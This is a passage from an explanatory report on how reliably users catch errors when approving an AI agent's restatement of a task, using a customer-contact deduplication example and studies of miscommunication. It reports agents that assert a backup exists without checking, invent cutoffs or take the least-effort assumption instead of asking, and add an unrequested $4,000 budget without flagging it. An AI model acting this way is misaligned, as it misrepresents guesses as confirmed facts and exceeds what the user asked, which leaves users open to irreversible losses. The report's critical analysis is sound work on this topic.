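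In that case, out of every 100 sentences, listeners misunderstood 39. Speakers noticed 21 of those failures and missed 18, a catch rate of 54%. They also wrongly doubted 7 of the 61 successes, a false rejection rate of 11%. When speakers believed a sentence had been understood, the chance of a misunderstanding was 25%, down from 39% overall. That is still too high to rely on before deleting anything.

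Another 37 people, who knew what each speaker meant, listened to recordings and estimated how often the listeners had understood. They estimated 56%, slightly below the true figure. Keysar concludes that the act of speaking causes the overestimation. This suggests that a colleague who knows what the user wants, but didn't write the request, might be better than the user at spotting an ambiguous phrase in an agent's restatement.

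Users approving an agent's statement could be better or worse judges than the speakers in the experiment. The speakers may have trusted their tone of voice to make their meaning clear, which users can't do in a typed request. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, the speakers overestimated themselves less when the ambiguity was in a word than when it was in the grammar. Henly's explanation is that they realized tone of voice can't show which sense of a word they mean. This finding may not make "duplicate" a safer case, because the speakers knew that every sentence was ambiguous, while a user who has never thought of a second meaning for "duplicate" has no reason to be cautious.

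Later work found an even larger gap. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes an experiment in which Chinese speakers believed that listeners understood them about 70% of the time, which was 26 percentage points too high. The listeners thought they had identified the right meaning 85% of the time, which was 41 points too high. American listeners who didn't know the language also overestimated how much they understood when they heard recordings of the same speakers.

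Some evidence suggests that people can sense when they are misunderstanding each other. In *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?* (Micklos and Walker, 2020), 44 pairs described abstract shapes to each other in a text chat over 72 rounds. People interpreting the descriptions were less confident in the rounds that failed. Rounds in which someone asked for clarification also failed more often, so people tended to ask when there was a problem. By contrast, the listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment were no more accurate when they felt confident.

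The task probably explains part of the difference. Nobody has a ready-made name for an abstract shape, so both people expect misunderstandings and look for them. "Duplicate" is an ordinary word whose meaning seems obvious, so users and agents have little reason to expect a misunderstanding. Agents may do better using terms that sound technical or odd, because users are more likely to ask what those mean.

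### Mismatches that are there to see

Some well-known experiments seem to show that people hardly notice what others say to them. These experiments are relevant to approval, but most concern mistakes visible in the words, so they are closer to fault A than to fault B.

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat online for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected each student to someone from another pair, who was discussing a cartoon of different people. Afterward, the researchers told the students this might have happened and offered them $3 for correctly saying whether it had.

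Across two versions of the task, 21 of the 34 students (62%) whose answers the researchers considered reliable said that their chat had been crossed with another. That overstates how many had noticed, because six of 20 other students (30%) whose chats were never crossed also said that theirs had been. A student's report that the chat was normal only roughly halved the odds that it had been crossed.

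The researchers also gave transcripts of the first version to four people who hadn't taken part and asked them to pick out the crossed chats. The four readers got 19 of 20 right. So the evidence was plain to anyone looking for it, and the students had missed it because they were busy with the conversation. Reading a transcript would not have revealed fault B, because the user's exchange with the agent would contain nothing odd.

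*(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) made the intrusion easier to control by replacing a single message while two students discussed a picture of six famous people. In one version, the new message mentioned someone who wasn't in the picture. A student might read, for example, that Oprah, "of these six", was an icon for women like the sender. In a second version, the person was in the picture but the message implied the wrong sex for the sender, even though the two students had met. Of the 68 students who gave reliable answers, 26 (38%) thought nothing had been inserted.

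The researchers then told the students there had been a fake message and asked them to find it in the transcript. Of the 26 who had missed it, 12 picked the right place, within three lines. Some of the other 14 may not have been able to tell which message was odd even then.

People can miss obvious nonsense face to face too. Yeshiva University describes an experiment in which 30 people each had a conversation with someone working for the researchers. Eight minutes in, that person said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and people often failed to notice. But casual conversation is partly a way of being friendly, and questioning a strange remark can seem rude. A user can question an approval screen without seeming rude, and has a practical reason to care what it contains.

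The *Moses illusion* is closer to approval because the person has a single sentence to check. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. In Erickson and Mattson's original experiment, people missed the error in about 52% of such questions despite knowing the relevant fact. The rate fell to 26.5% when people instead judged statements as true or false, with the wrong name at the start. The illusion disappeared when the wrong name had no connection to the story, such as Nixon.

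One explanation is that people politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this by offering "can't say" as one of four answers to every question and warning people that some questions had no answer. Even so, 98 students gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the questions with a wrong name. They chose "can't say" for 39% of those questions (this report's catch rate) and 11% of the sound ones (its false rejection rate). In later experiments in the series, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

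Some of those students may not have known the right name. But when the researchers checked people's knowledge in a second experiment and dropped the questions whose answers they didn't know, the rate only fell from 54% to 52%. More likely, readers accept a sentence if it roughly matches what they remember. Moses and Noah are both biblical leaders, just as customers and suppliers are both groups a company deals with. This fits fault A very well. It also suggests that a restatement should begin with the words most likely to be wrong, although Erickson and Mattson changed the question format at the same time.

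People who fall for the illusion may still have a slight sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked people to answer first under time pressure while doing another task, and then again with time to think. When people missed the wrong name, they were less confident than on sound questions, even in their quick answers. A plain yes doesn't record this doubt. But the doubt arises because the sentence conflicts with what people know about Noah, whereas in fault B, "remove duplicate contacts" doesn't conflict with anything the user knows.

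In research on *choice blindness*, people accept and even defend something they didn't choose. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people rate moral statements on a paper survey, then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that a practice should be banned might now appear to have agreed that it should be allowed. People missed more than half of the reversals when they went over their answers, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

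This is a failure to notice words on a page as well as a failure to remember an earlier answer. Some people may not have cared much about the statements, and a user usually cares more about a task they asked for. But people defended the reversed answers, so if an agent asks a user to explain why they approved a restatement, a good explanation doesn't prove that the restatement matches what they originally wanted. People can come up with reasons for whatever is in front of them.

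| Experiment | What went wrong | Caught | False alarms | Visible in the words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences | The listener took the other meaning | 54% | 11% | No |
| Crossed chats | Messages came from another conversation | 62% | 30% | Yes |
| Moses questions | A related name replaced the right one | 39% | 11% | Yes |
| Reversed survey answers | Two statements had the opposite meaning | Under 50% | – | Yes |

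Only the first row is about double readings, and its 54% is probably too optimistic for fault B. Those speakers had both meanings of every sentence in mind and knew that the listener might pick the wrong one. A user who can think of only one meaning has to notice a misunderstanding without suspecting that one is possible. Better attention would catch many of the errors in the other three rows, so the measures that help with fault A should help there too.

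### Scope, reference and degree

An agent can't define every word in a request, so it needs a way to choose which ones to define. Lahiri suggests concentrating on the points where different models or agents would write programs that behave differently. If five attempts at the contacts request produced three programs that compare email addresses and two that compare names, the agent would know that "duplicate" needs attention. But all five attempts may follow the usual reading, and the programs would then match even if the user meant something less usual.

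Some kinds of phrase cause misunderstandings often enough that an agent could look for them directly. The examples below are invented, but all are ordinary requests.

| Request | One reading | Another reading | A restatement that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the drafts and emails from last year." | Every draft, and last year's emails | Last year's drafts and last year's emails | "I'll delete drafts and emails from last year and keep this year's drafts." |
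| "Only archive the 2023 invoices." | Leave invoices from other years alone | Archive the 2023 invoices but don't delete them | "I'll archive the 2023 invoices, delete nothing, and leave other years alone." |
| "All refunds don't need a manager's approval." | No refund needs approval | Some refunds need approval and some don't | "I'll issue every refund without asking a manager." |
| "Remove the old files." | Files that a newer version has replaced | Files nobody has changed for a year | "I'll remove the 14 files last changed before October 2025." |
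| "Clean up the report." | Correct the spelling and layout | Rewrite the weak parts and cut repetition | "I'll correct spelling and layout and leave every sentence in place." |

The first three are problems of *scope*, meaning how much of the sentence a word or phrase applies to. Like the sentence about Angela and the gun, they can often be settled in speech by stressing a word. "Only archive the *2023* invoices" and "only *archive* the 2023 invoices" sound different but look the same when typed. The agent can usually best resolve the ambiguity by saying what will happen to the things the user might have left out, such as this year's drafts or the invoices from 2022. The restatement of the second request does this and is safe under either reading, unless the user also wants something done to other years.

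With "the old files", the problem is *reference*, or which things the phrase picks out. This is easier to solve if the agent can list the files. Clark and Brennan describe people solving the same problem by pointing. For example, when someone asks about the color of a flower in a photograph, the listener points to one and checks that it is the right one. A list of 14 filenames works in much the same way if the user recognizes the names. With 4,000 files, the agent would have to use a rule instead, and the user would have to judge whether "last changed before October 2025" matches what they mean by "old". The rule may fit most of the files but not a contract that nobody has edited in years because it is still in force.

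"Clean up" can mean anything from correcting a comma to rewriting the whole report, and replacing it with "tidy" or "improve" doesn't make clear how much the agent will change. The agent has to state a limit, preferably the largest change it intends to make, because a user who accepts that will probably accept the smaller ones. If the agent says "I'll correct spelling and layout and leave every sentence in place," a user who wanted more can object. But a user who only vaguely feels that the report is untidy may not know how much rewriting they want until they see some of it.

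## Assumptions the user cannot judge and wishes not yet settled

Premise 3 requires that the user can tell whether each statement in the restatement is right. The user may lack a fact, lack the expertise to judge a method, or not yet have decided what they want. For example, a user who doesn't know how much rewriting a report needs can't judge a sentence that sets the amount, however clear the sentence is.

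| What the agent writes | What the marketing manager lacks | What a yes expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "A nightly backup of the list exists." | Knowledge of the company's systems | Trust that the agent has found out |
| "Two names match if their similarity score is at least 0.85." | Expertise in matching records | Deference to the agent's method |
| "Partners who share an address count as one contact." | A view on the question | A preference made on the spot |

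The log records the same approval in all three rows. A manager who knows nothing about backups is as likely to approve the first statement when it is false as when it is true, so the approval is no evidence that the backup exists. The same is true of the similarity score. In the third row, however, there may be no right answer until the manager gives one, so it makes little sense to ask how often the agent's statement was wrong before then.

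### Facts the agent could look up

The agent may wrongly treat the manager's yes about the backup as confirmation. It would then mistake its own guess for something the user said, and might rely on it more heavily in later steps than it would on a guess.

The agent can often find out more easily than the manager whether the data is backed up. It may be able to read the backup schedule, look for a file from last night and check that the file includes the customer table. A schedule shows that someone meant to make backups, and a recent file shows that one ran, but only restoring a copy shows that the backup works.

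Fully testing the backup may cost too much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no usable backup exists and a 5% chance that the deletion goes wrong badly enough to need one. If the two are independent, the chance of permanently losing records is 0.5%. If rebuilding them would cost $40,000, the expected loss is $200, which easily justifies a quick look at the backup folder but perhaps not a test restore that takes a technician a day. Exporting the list before deleting anything might take a minute, and the agent could then recover from a bad deletion without the nightly backup.

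The company might also bar the agent from the backup system and forbid extra copies of customer data. The agent could then ask whoever runs the database whether a backup exists, or mark the duplicates as inactive instead of deleting them. If neither is possible, it can tell the manager that it couldn't check for a backup and that without one the deletion is permanent. The manager still doesn't know whether a backup exists, but can judge whether to take the risk or call a colleague first.

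An agent should ask users the questions that only they can answer. In the aquarium task described earlier, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the same agent consistently assumed the opposite for the Seattle Children's Museum. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, so in both cases the agent made the assumption that required the least work. It could not have found out where the family lived by searching either website, but the user could have answered in one word.

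### Expertise the user handed over

People often delegate a task because they don't know how to do it. The marketing manager could learn how similarity scores work and what 0.85 means for this list, but that would take about as much effort as removing the duplicates by hand. Deferring to the agent can be sensible, just as people defer to an accountant. The manager's confidence then has to come from the agent's record on similar jobs, which the manager can't learn from the restatement.

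Expertise in the general field doesn't always help. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, asked nine practitioners who had built systems with language models to grade a model's outputs. Five of them didn't trust their own grades on some criteria, because an automated check could do better. For example, a short program can count words exactly, while a person can only estimate at a glance, so asking an expert to approve "the summary is under 200 words" wastes their attention.

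Users who can't judge a whole statement may check the parts they can. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people decide whether an agent's finished answers were correct. For half the tasks, the interface added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Nine of the twelve checked calculations, and one participant said of the agent's search, "I can't really check that." Participants often verified clear-cut parts such as calculations while missing an error elsewhere.

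Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary interface and 77% with the list. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came from the right answers, because participants rejected two without the list and none with it. But the list also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

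The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement. They also reviewed finished work and could check it in a browser, while someone approving a restatement has no finished answer to inspect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that showing users an assumption will enable them to judge it, and it may instead make them feel that someone has dealt with it.

An agent can sometimes ask about a consequence the user understands instead of a technical choice. Few marketing managers have a view on whether 0.85 is the right similarity threshold for matching customer records, but most could say whether "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" with the same phone number are one customer. A handful of examples won't reveal every pair the rule gets wrong, though.

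### Preferences made in the asking

The user in fault E may not yet have a preference about the two partners who share a mailbox. Research on *constructed preferences* suggests that people often form a preference when asked, based on whatever the question makes prominent.

The classic demonstration is *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The other might give a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

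Many people chose the safer of two bets but, when asked to name a price for each, often put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found similar reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic concluded more broadly in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that asking people for a preference often helps to create it.

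An agent could get contradictory approvals in the same way. "Shall I merge contacts that share an address, so the office doesn't get the newsletter twice?" and "Shall I keep a separate record for every customer?" both sound sensible, so a user might say yes to whichever the agent asked. The agent would be wrong to conclude that the answer showed what the user had wanted all along.

Some wishes do not depend on how the question is worded. Users know they don't want their customer list destroyed, however they are asked. The bets were unfamiliar and almost equally good, so people lost little by reversing themselves. The problem arises mainly with questions the user has never faced and on which neither option is plainly better. The question about the shared mailbox fits that description fairly well.

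### Criteria that change when people see results

Sometimes people can't form a preference from a description and have to see the work first. Shankar and colleagues named one version of this *criteria drift*. In their study, nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organizations in 100 tweets. The participants edited criteria that EvalGen suggested and graded outputs, and seeing the outputs changed what they were looking for.

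Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every name the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another began to wonder whether the model should be allowed to report "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

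Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade some outputs to find those criteria. Someone who approves an objective before any work exists has no outputs to grade, so they may not yet know all their criteria. If they later reject the result, the agent may still have done exactly what they approved, and they may have approved it in good faith.

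One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A user who has approved a rule in writing might likewise stand by it after seeing a result they dislike, and the agent would count this as a second confirmation.

The study was small and recruited participants through a call on Twitter, so it shows that criteria drift happens, not how common it is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar in people using an agent. Five of their first twelve participants wanted to add items to a food order after seeing the menu. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. Probably none of them had a view on this before learning that the prices varied.

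Later work questions how much of the drift comes from people discovering what they want. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found drift among both experts and lay users, but some themes became less common in their criteria once they were reviewing outputs. The examples may have narrowed their attention. If so, a user who sees a sample of merged contacts with a misspelled name might start to care about spelling and forget about opt-outs, which don't appear in the sample.

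*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) raises a related possibility, which it calls *target emergence*. Two people with similar goals could end up wanting different things because an AI system showed them different proposals. The paper suggests testing this by following experts as they revise charts with an AI assistant, but reports no results. If the effect is real, the options an agent offers partly determine the wish its work must later satisfy.

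Judgments can also vary without any obvious cause. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. But individual ratings varied so much that a person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had really changed.

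Zhang and colleagues then used the first ratings to tune a system that selects ideas. The tuned system agreed better with those ratings, but its apparent gains disappeared after the researchers corrected for how people's ratings of the same idea had changed. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, however, stayed about the same. This suggests that a user's general priority ("never email someone who has opted out") may be safer for an agent to carry into the next task than the user's verdict on one result. But the study involved scientists rating ideas, which is a harder judgment than most office work requires, so applying it to agents is an extrapolation.

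*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes letting users see and revise a research agent's criteria before it starts, and revisit them after reading the report. It notes that reviewing criteria takes time, especially for people who don't know the choices, and leaves open how much effort users would accept. It also mentions a pilot survey for another research tool, MyScholarQA, in which users accepted some effort at the start but disliked restating their needs for every query.

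### Learning from later corrections

If people know what they want only after seeing the work, an agent can learn from what they say at that point. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *LiveAsset*. They first examined 331 messages in which people corrected a coding agent or clarified a request. In 135 of them (41%), the person identified a problem without saying what they wanted instead. An agent that is told only "This is wrong" can infer that it misunderstood something, but not what it misunderstood.

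LiveAsset reads each correction together with the work before and after it. In one example, an agent drafts a review of a hair styler. The user asks how the styler helps on busy mornings, and later objects when the agent invents a claim that it saves ten minutes. From the two corrections and the revised drafts, LiveAsset stores an explanation (the review should connect features to the user's routine and rest on real experience), a requirement (leave a placeholder when the user hasn't timed something) and a fact (this user hasn't timed the styler). When a similar request comes in, LiveAsset gives all three to the agent, then checks the draft against them before the user sees it.

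The researchers compared it with an agent that remembered nothing and one that received the full record of the earlier conversation. The table shows the results with GPT-6 Luna as the underlying model. The first three rows give the share of learned requirements the agent met, and the last two give task scores.

| Test | No memory | Full record | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and reports, same request again | 22% | 80% | 93% |
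| Shopping and travel advice, same request again | 13% | 88% | 95% |
| Orders and bookings, same request again | 23% | 79% | 90% |
| Notes and helpdesk work, changed request | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| Office procedures, changed request | 82% | 86% | 86% |

Most of the gain came from having any record of the corrections. LiveAsset added a useful amount when the agent repeated the same request, but little when the request changed. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the full record scored 96% on the notes and helpdesk tasks, clearly better than LiveAsset's 87%. On shopping and travel advice, the full record also produced more completed tasks with both models, though LiveAsset met more of the learned requirements.

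More fundamentally, the evaluation did not test unsettled wishes. A program played the user, with access to the scoring criteria and any hidden preferences, all fixed from the start, and revealed them gradually through its corrections. The results show that an agent can recover fixed wishes from indirect complaints, but not how well it would do with someone who changes their mind about shared mailboxes after seeing the merged list.

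Learning from corrections also requires that the first mistake be tolerable. A bad first draft of the hair styler review wastes a few minutes, but a bad first newsletter has already reached the customer who opted out by the time anyone can correct it, so a preview matters more for that kind of task.

### When the user lets a wrong inference stand

A system that learns from corrections learns nothing when the user stays silent. Most simulated users are cooperative and volunteer what the agent needs, but Xie, Yang and colleagues searched for realistic user behavior that makes agents fail at tasks that remain solvable (*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, 2026). One such behavior is the *uncorrected assumption*, in which the user says nothing about a wrong inference or an incomplete piece of work.

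The researchers compared 139 pairs of conversations to see how such behavior leads to failure. In each pair, the agent succeeded with an ordinary simulated user and failed at the same task with a more difficult one. Uncorrected assumptions often occurred in conversations where the agent also accepted the user's loose description of, say, a phone's settings without running the diagnostic tool that would have checked it. Similarly, the agent with the imaginary backup could check for one but instead relies on a user who doesn't know whether it exists.

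In one pair, a user wants a program that describes the weather from temperature and wind speed. The agent asks about the units, the cutoffs for words like "cold" and the style of the phrases, all in one message. The difficult user says the units weren't specified and asks for a simple phrase, but doesn't answer the question about cutoffs. The agent makes up its own cutoffs and delivers the program. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, the program produces "freezing with a light breeze", but the user's requirements called for "cold and gentle". The ordinary user gives the cutoffs when asked, and the agent gets the program right. With the difficult user, the agent could have asked again or shown the cutoffs it meant to use.

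Scores fell in all 28 combinations of agent and task type, by a median of 22.9 percentage points, when the user had the most damaging personality the search found for each setting. Those personalities mix several behaviors, so the drop isn't the effect of silence alone, and the links between behavior and error are associations. The drop also depended on which model played the user. In telephone support tasks, the same personality lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.3 points when one model played the user and by less than 5 when either of two others did. These numbers are a poor basis for predicting how often real users let errors pass, but they do show that current agents may fail to check an assumption even when they can.

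### Who answers for an approval

Suppose the agent deletes the wrong records and there is no backup to restore. The log contains the sentence "A nightly backup of the list exists," followed by the manager's approval. People disagree about whether that approval makes the manager responsible.

The case for holding the manager responsible is stronger than it may look. The sentence was short and in plain English. The manager works for the company and could have asked the IT department or refused to approve something they didn't know to be true. The agent's developer has no way of knowing how this company stores its data. People routinely take responsibility for decisions that rest on expertise they lack, as when a client signs off an architect's plans. If an approval counted only for statements the user could verify personally, nobody could authorize an agent to do anything they didn't understand,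 and delegation would be much less useful.

The opposing case draws on the ethics of informed consent in medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish consent that satisfies an institution's rules from consent in which a person authorizes what happens with substantial understanding and free from control by others. A signature can meet the first standard without meeting the second. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, and added that bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature doesn't fulfil this duty. By these standards, a manager who approves a similarity score of 0.85 has authorized very little.

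A patient who consents to an operation accepts its disclosed risks but doesn't excuse the surgeon's carelessness. Likewise, a manager who knowingly accepts the risk of deleting without a backup doesn't excuse an agent that says a backup exists without checking. The comparison is imperfect because patients are often frightened and have few alternatives, while a manager can usually do the job another way.

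Ben Green makes a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before relying on either.

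Green writes about officials whose decisions affect other people, often made with software the officials didn't choose. Someone using an agent for their own work has more freedom and more reason to care about the result, but Green's demand for evidence also applies here. A company that counts user approval as a safeguard should be able to show that users catch errors in the kind of statement it asks them to approve, because approval from users who can't catch them protects the company more than the user.

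It is probably most defensible to hold responsible whoever could have known better. For the backup, that is mainly whoever built or deployed an agent that could have checked and didn't, though a manager who realized they were guessing shares some of the responsibility. For the similarity score, it is whoever offered the agent as competent to choose one. The research on simulated users fits this approach. Human reviewers examined 150 failed conversations with difficult but legitimate users, and in 143 they found a specific mistake by the agent and something feasible it could have done instead. However, Xie and colleagues had asked the reviewers to look for such mistakes, and the reviewers were explaining failures, not assigning blame.

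When two partners share a mailbox, the manager has the authority to decide whether they count as one contact for the newsletter, and should answer for that decision, provided the agent explained what would follow from each option. But if one of the partners has opted out of marketing mail, the manager's approval can't withdraw that opt-out.

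## What objective, constraint, assumption and non-goal fields add

The agent could have restated the contacts request in one sentence: "I'll remove duplicate contacts from the customer list by Thursday evening and keep one record from each set." Splitting the restatement into fields makes each part easier to find. It also makes the agent address topics it might otherwise have skipped, which probably matters more because users rarely catch omissions. In the one-sentence version, the agent would have had little reason to mention the backup.

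A heading doesn't guarantee a useful entry, so each field needs a test for what belongs in it.

| Field | Test for an entry | Weak entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does it help the agent choose between two ways of doing the task? | Remove duplicate contacts from the customer list | Remove duplicate contacts so that nobody gets Friday's newsletter twice |
| Constraints | Could the agent do the task and still break it, and would the user then object? | Handle customer data responsibly | Anyone who has opted out of marketing mail stays opted out |
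| Assumptions | Could it be false, and would the agent then need to do something different? | The customer list contains contacts | Each customer uses only one email address |
| Non-goals | Might the user expect it, or a sensible agent do it, if nobody mentioned it? | No changes to the text of the newsletter | Misspelled names stay as they are |

### An objective without a purpose

The original objective includes a task and a deadline but no reason for the task. The marketing manager could have any of several reasons, and each would require different work.

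| Why the manager wants it | What would serve that purpose |
|---|---|
| Nobody should get the newsletter twice | Leave the extra records out of this mailing, without deleting anything |
| The mailing provider charges for each contact | Remove the extra records from the provider's system |
| Two sales representatives keep phoning the same customer | Merge the records, so that the notes from both survive |

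Deleting the extra records meets the stated objective in all three cases. But it is an unnecessary risk if the manager only cares about the newsletter, and it destroys sales notes if the manager wants one history per customer.

A stated purpose lets the user catch an agent working toward the wrong goal, like the one that planned a holiday when the user needed a business trip. The agent can also check its method against the purpose. If the purpose is that nobody gets the newsletter twice, matching records by email address doesn't work, because Ana has both a work and a home address on the list and would get two copies. The agent could notice this before it shows the manager anything.

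If the user never gave a purpose, the one the agent states is a guess, and a sensible guess can make the rest of the restatement sound right even when it isn't. A manager whose real concern is the provider's bill would probably still agree that nobody should get a newsletter twice. The agent can reduce this risk by marking the purpose as its own guess.

A purpose can also be too broad. "Clean up the customer data to improve engagement" would cover deleting every customer who hasn't opened a newsletter this year. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that an assistant should consider the user's underlying intent but shouldn't pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for instance, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must not message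 them on its own. On this view, the purpose helps the agent choose how to do the task but doesn't authorize extra tasks.

### Constraints, and what "none" means

"Keep one record from each set of duplicates" works as a constraint, but "Handle customer data responsibly" is too vague because almost any result could pass for responsible. Conditions on the result are usually safer than instructions about the method. "Anyone who has opted out stays opted out" applies whichever record the agent keeps, while "keep the newest record" gives the right result only if the newest record has everything that matters.

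Concrete limits give the user something to correct. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip from San Francisco to London on March 15–18. Before booking, the assistant lists what it intends to do, including having the user arrive in London on March 15, and asks whether that sounds right. Flights on this route usually land the next day, so the user would have to leave on the 14th. A user who meant to leave on the 15th can then correct the date.

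The same list includes a total budget of $4,000 and a promise to finish all bookings within 24 hours, neither of which the user had asked for. The assistant says it is assuming a preference for non-stop flights, but it doesn't mark the budget as an assumption. A spending limit protects the user even if the assistant made up the figure, and the user can change it. But a user in a hurry could mistake $4,000 for a limit their company had set.

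A field that reads "Constraints: none" could mean that the user gave no constraints, that the agent looked for some and found none, or that it never looked. A user may well read it as "there are none". The agent can avoid this by saying what it has and hasn't checked: "You gave no constraints, and I haven't looked at the company's rules on deleting customer records." The manager may not know those rules but can ask someone who does. Users could easily overlook the word "none", as most voters overlooked blank races on a printed ballot. A short list can also mislead, because two sensible constraints look complete, as the pruned fault trees did.

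The four fields also have no natural place for a preference that the agent may trade off against others. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) begins with a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000, will accept an SUV or a minivan, and would prefer lower running costs. The paper proposes a framework for diagnosing bad advice that separates hard constraints, such as the seats, from soft preferences, such as the running costs. An agent that treats the preference as a constraint may reject a suitable car because it costs a few dollars more a month to run, while one that omits the preference may choose a car that is expensive to run.

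In the contacts example, the manager might prefer to keep whichever record has the fuller postal address, but not if that loses an opt-out. The agent could write this under constraints if it uses the word "prefer" and says what takes priority. Without the priority, a preference may give the agent little guidance. As Hallak and colleagues point out, someone who asks for a "large and cheap" car hasn't said how much money the extra space is worth.

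### Assumptions the agent didn't notice making

An agent can list only the assumptions it has noticed, so this field tends to miss the ones that most need checking, such as the one behind fault B. The heading could even do some harm if the user sees one entry about backups and concludes that the agent didn't have to guess about anything else.

Agents inevitably guess a lot. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models acting as agents are expected to fill in missing instructions themselves while controlling side effects. An agent that tries to recall these guesses will probably come up with the obvious ones.

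The plan is a better place to look for assumptions. For each step, the agent can ask what must be true for that step to give the right result.

| Step in the plan | What must be true | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Group records by email address | Each customer uses only one address | Ana, who signed up from work and from home |
| Group records by email address | Each address belongs to only one customer | The two partners who share an office mailbox |
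| Keep the newest record in each group | The newest record has everything worth keeping | The customer whose older record holds the opt-out |
| Delete the rest | Someone can restore a record deleted by mistake | Every customer, if there is no backup |

These four conditions correspond to faults B, E, C and D, and the agent can write them down without suspecting any of the faults. It can then check some of them itself, for instance by searching for addresses that appear with two different names. The agent still has to think of the right condition for each step, and a long plan would produce a long list. But "what must be true for this to work?" is a much narrower question than "what am I assuming?"

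Another distinction from Hallak and colleagues would help here. Inferences have some support in the request, while assumptions come from the model's general background knowledge. If a car buyer mentions harsh winters, an adviser has good reason to ask about driving in snow, but the remark doesn't establish that the buyer requires all-wheel drive. In the contacts request, the mention of a newsletter supports the inference that the company uses the list for mailings, but nothing supports the claim about a backup. The user can check an inference by recalling what they said, but needs other evidence to check an assumption about the company's systems.

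Models don't always label their assumptions when a format tells them to. Hallak and colleagues had seven models give car advice under set headings, then ran a simple program that looked for explicit labels on each model's assumptions. Out of 100 answers per model, the program flagged 41 from GPT-5 and 35 from Mistral-14B for missing labels, but none from Claude Opus or Llama-70B. The program checked only for the labels, so an answer could pass with a poor assumption that was labelled, or fail because of its formatting.

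### Non-goals that exclude too much

There is no end to the things an agent won't do, so listing most of them as non-goals would waste the user's time. For example, "No changes to the text or the schedule of the newsletter" adds little, because nothing in the request suggests that the agent should edit the newsletter. "Misspelled names stay as they are" is more useful, because an agent that goes through every record will come across misspelled names, and correcting them would please some managers and alarm others. Entries like this show where the user and the agent disagree about what the job includes.

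Standing rules can keep the list short. For example, OpenAI forbids its models to engage in hacking, deception, resource acquisition, self-modification or other high-risk activities unless their instructions explicitly authorize it. An agent that already follows such rules doesn't need to repeat them in each restatement, and reading "I will not hack any systems" above a list of duplicate contacts is unlikely to reassure a manager.

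Non-goals sound cautious, so a user may accept one that rules out something they wanted. This is less of a problem with the other fields. For example, the agent might write, "I won't change any record that stays on the list." This non-goal forbids the simplest fix for fault C, which is to copy the opt-out from the older record to the newer one before deleting the older one. The manager has no obvious reason to object, though, because the agent is offering to change less.

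The agent can show what would be lost by stating what it won't do: "I won't change any record that stays on the list, so opt-outs and phone numbers that appear only on deleted records will be lost." Most managers would then see that they need to decide whether to accept that loss.

### Entries that could go in two fields

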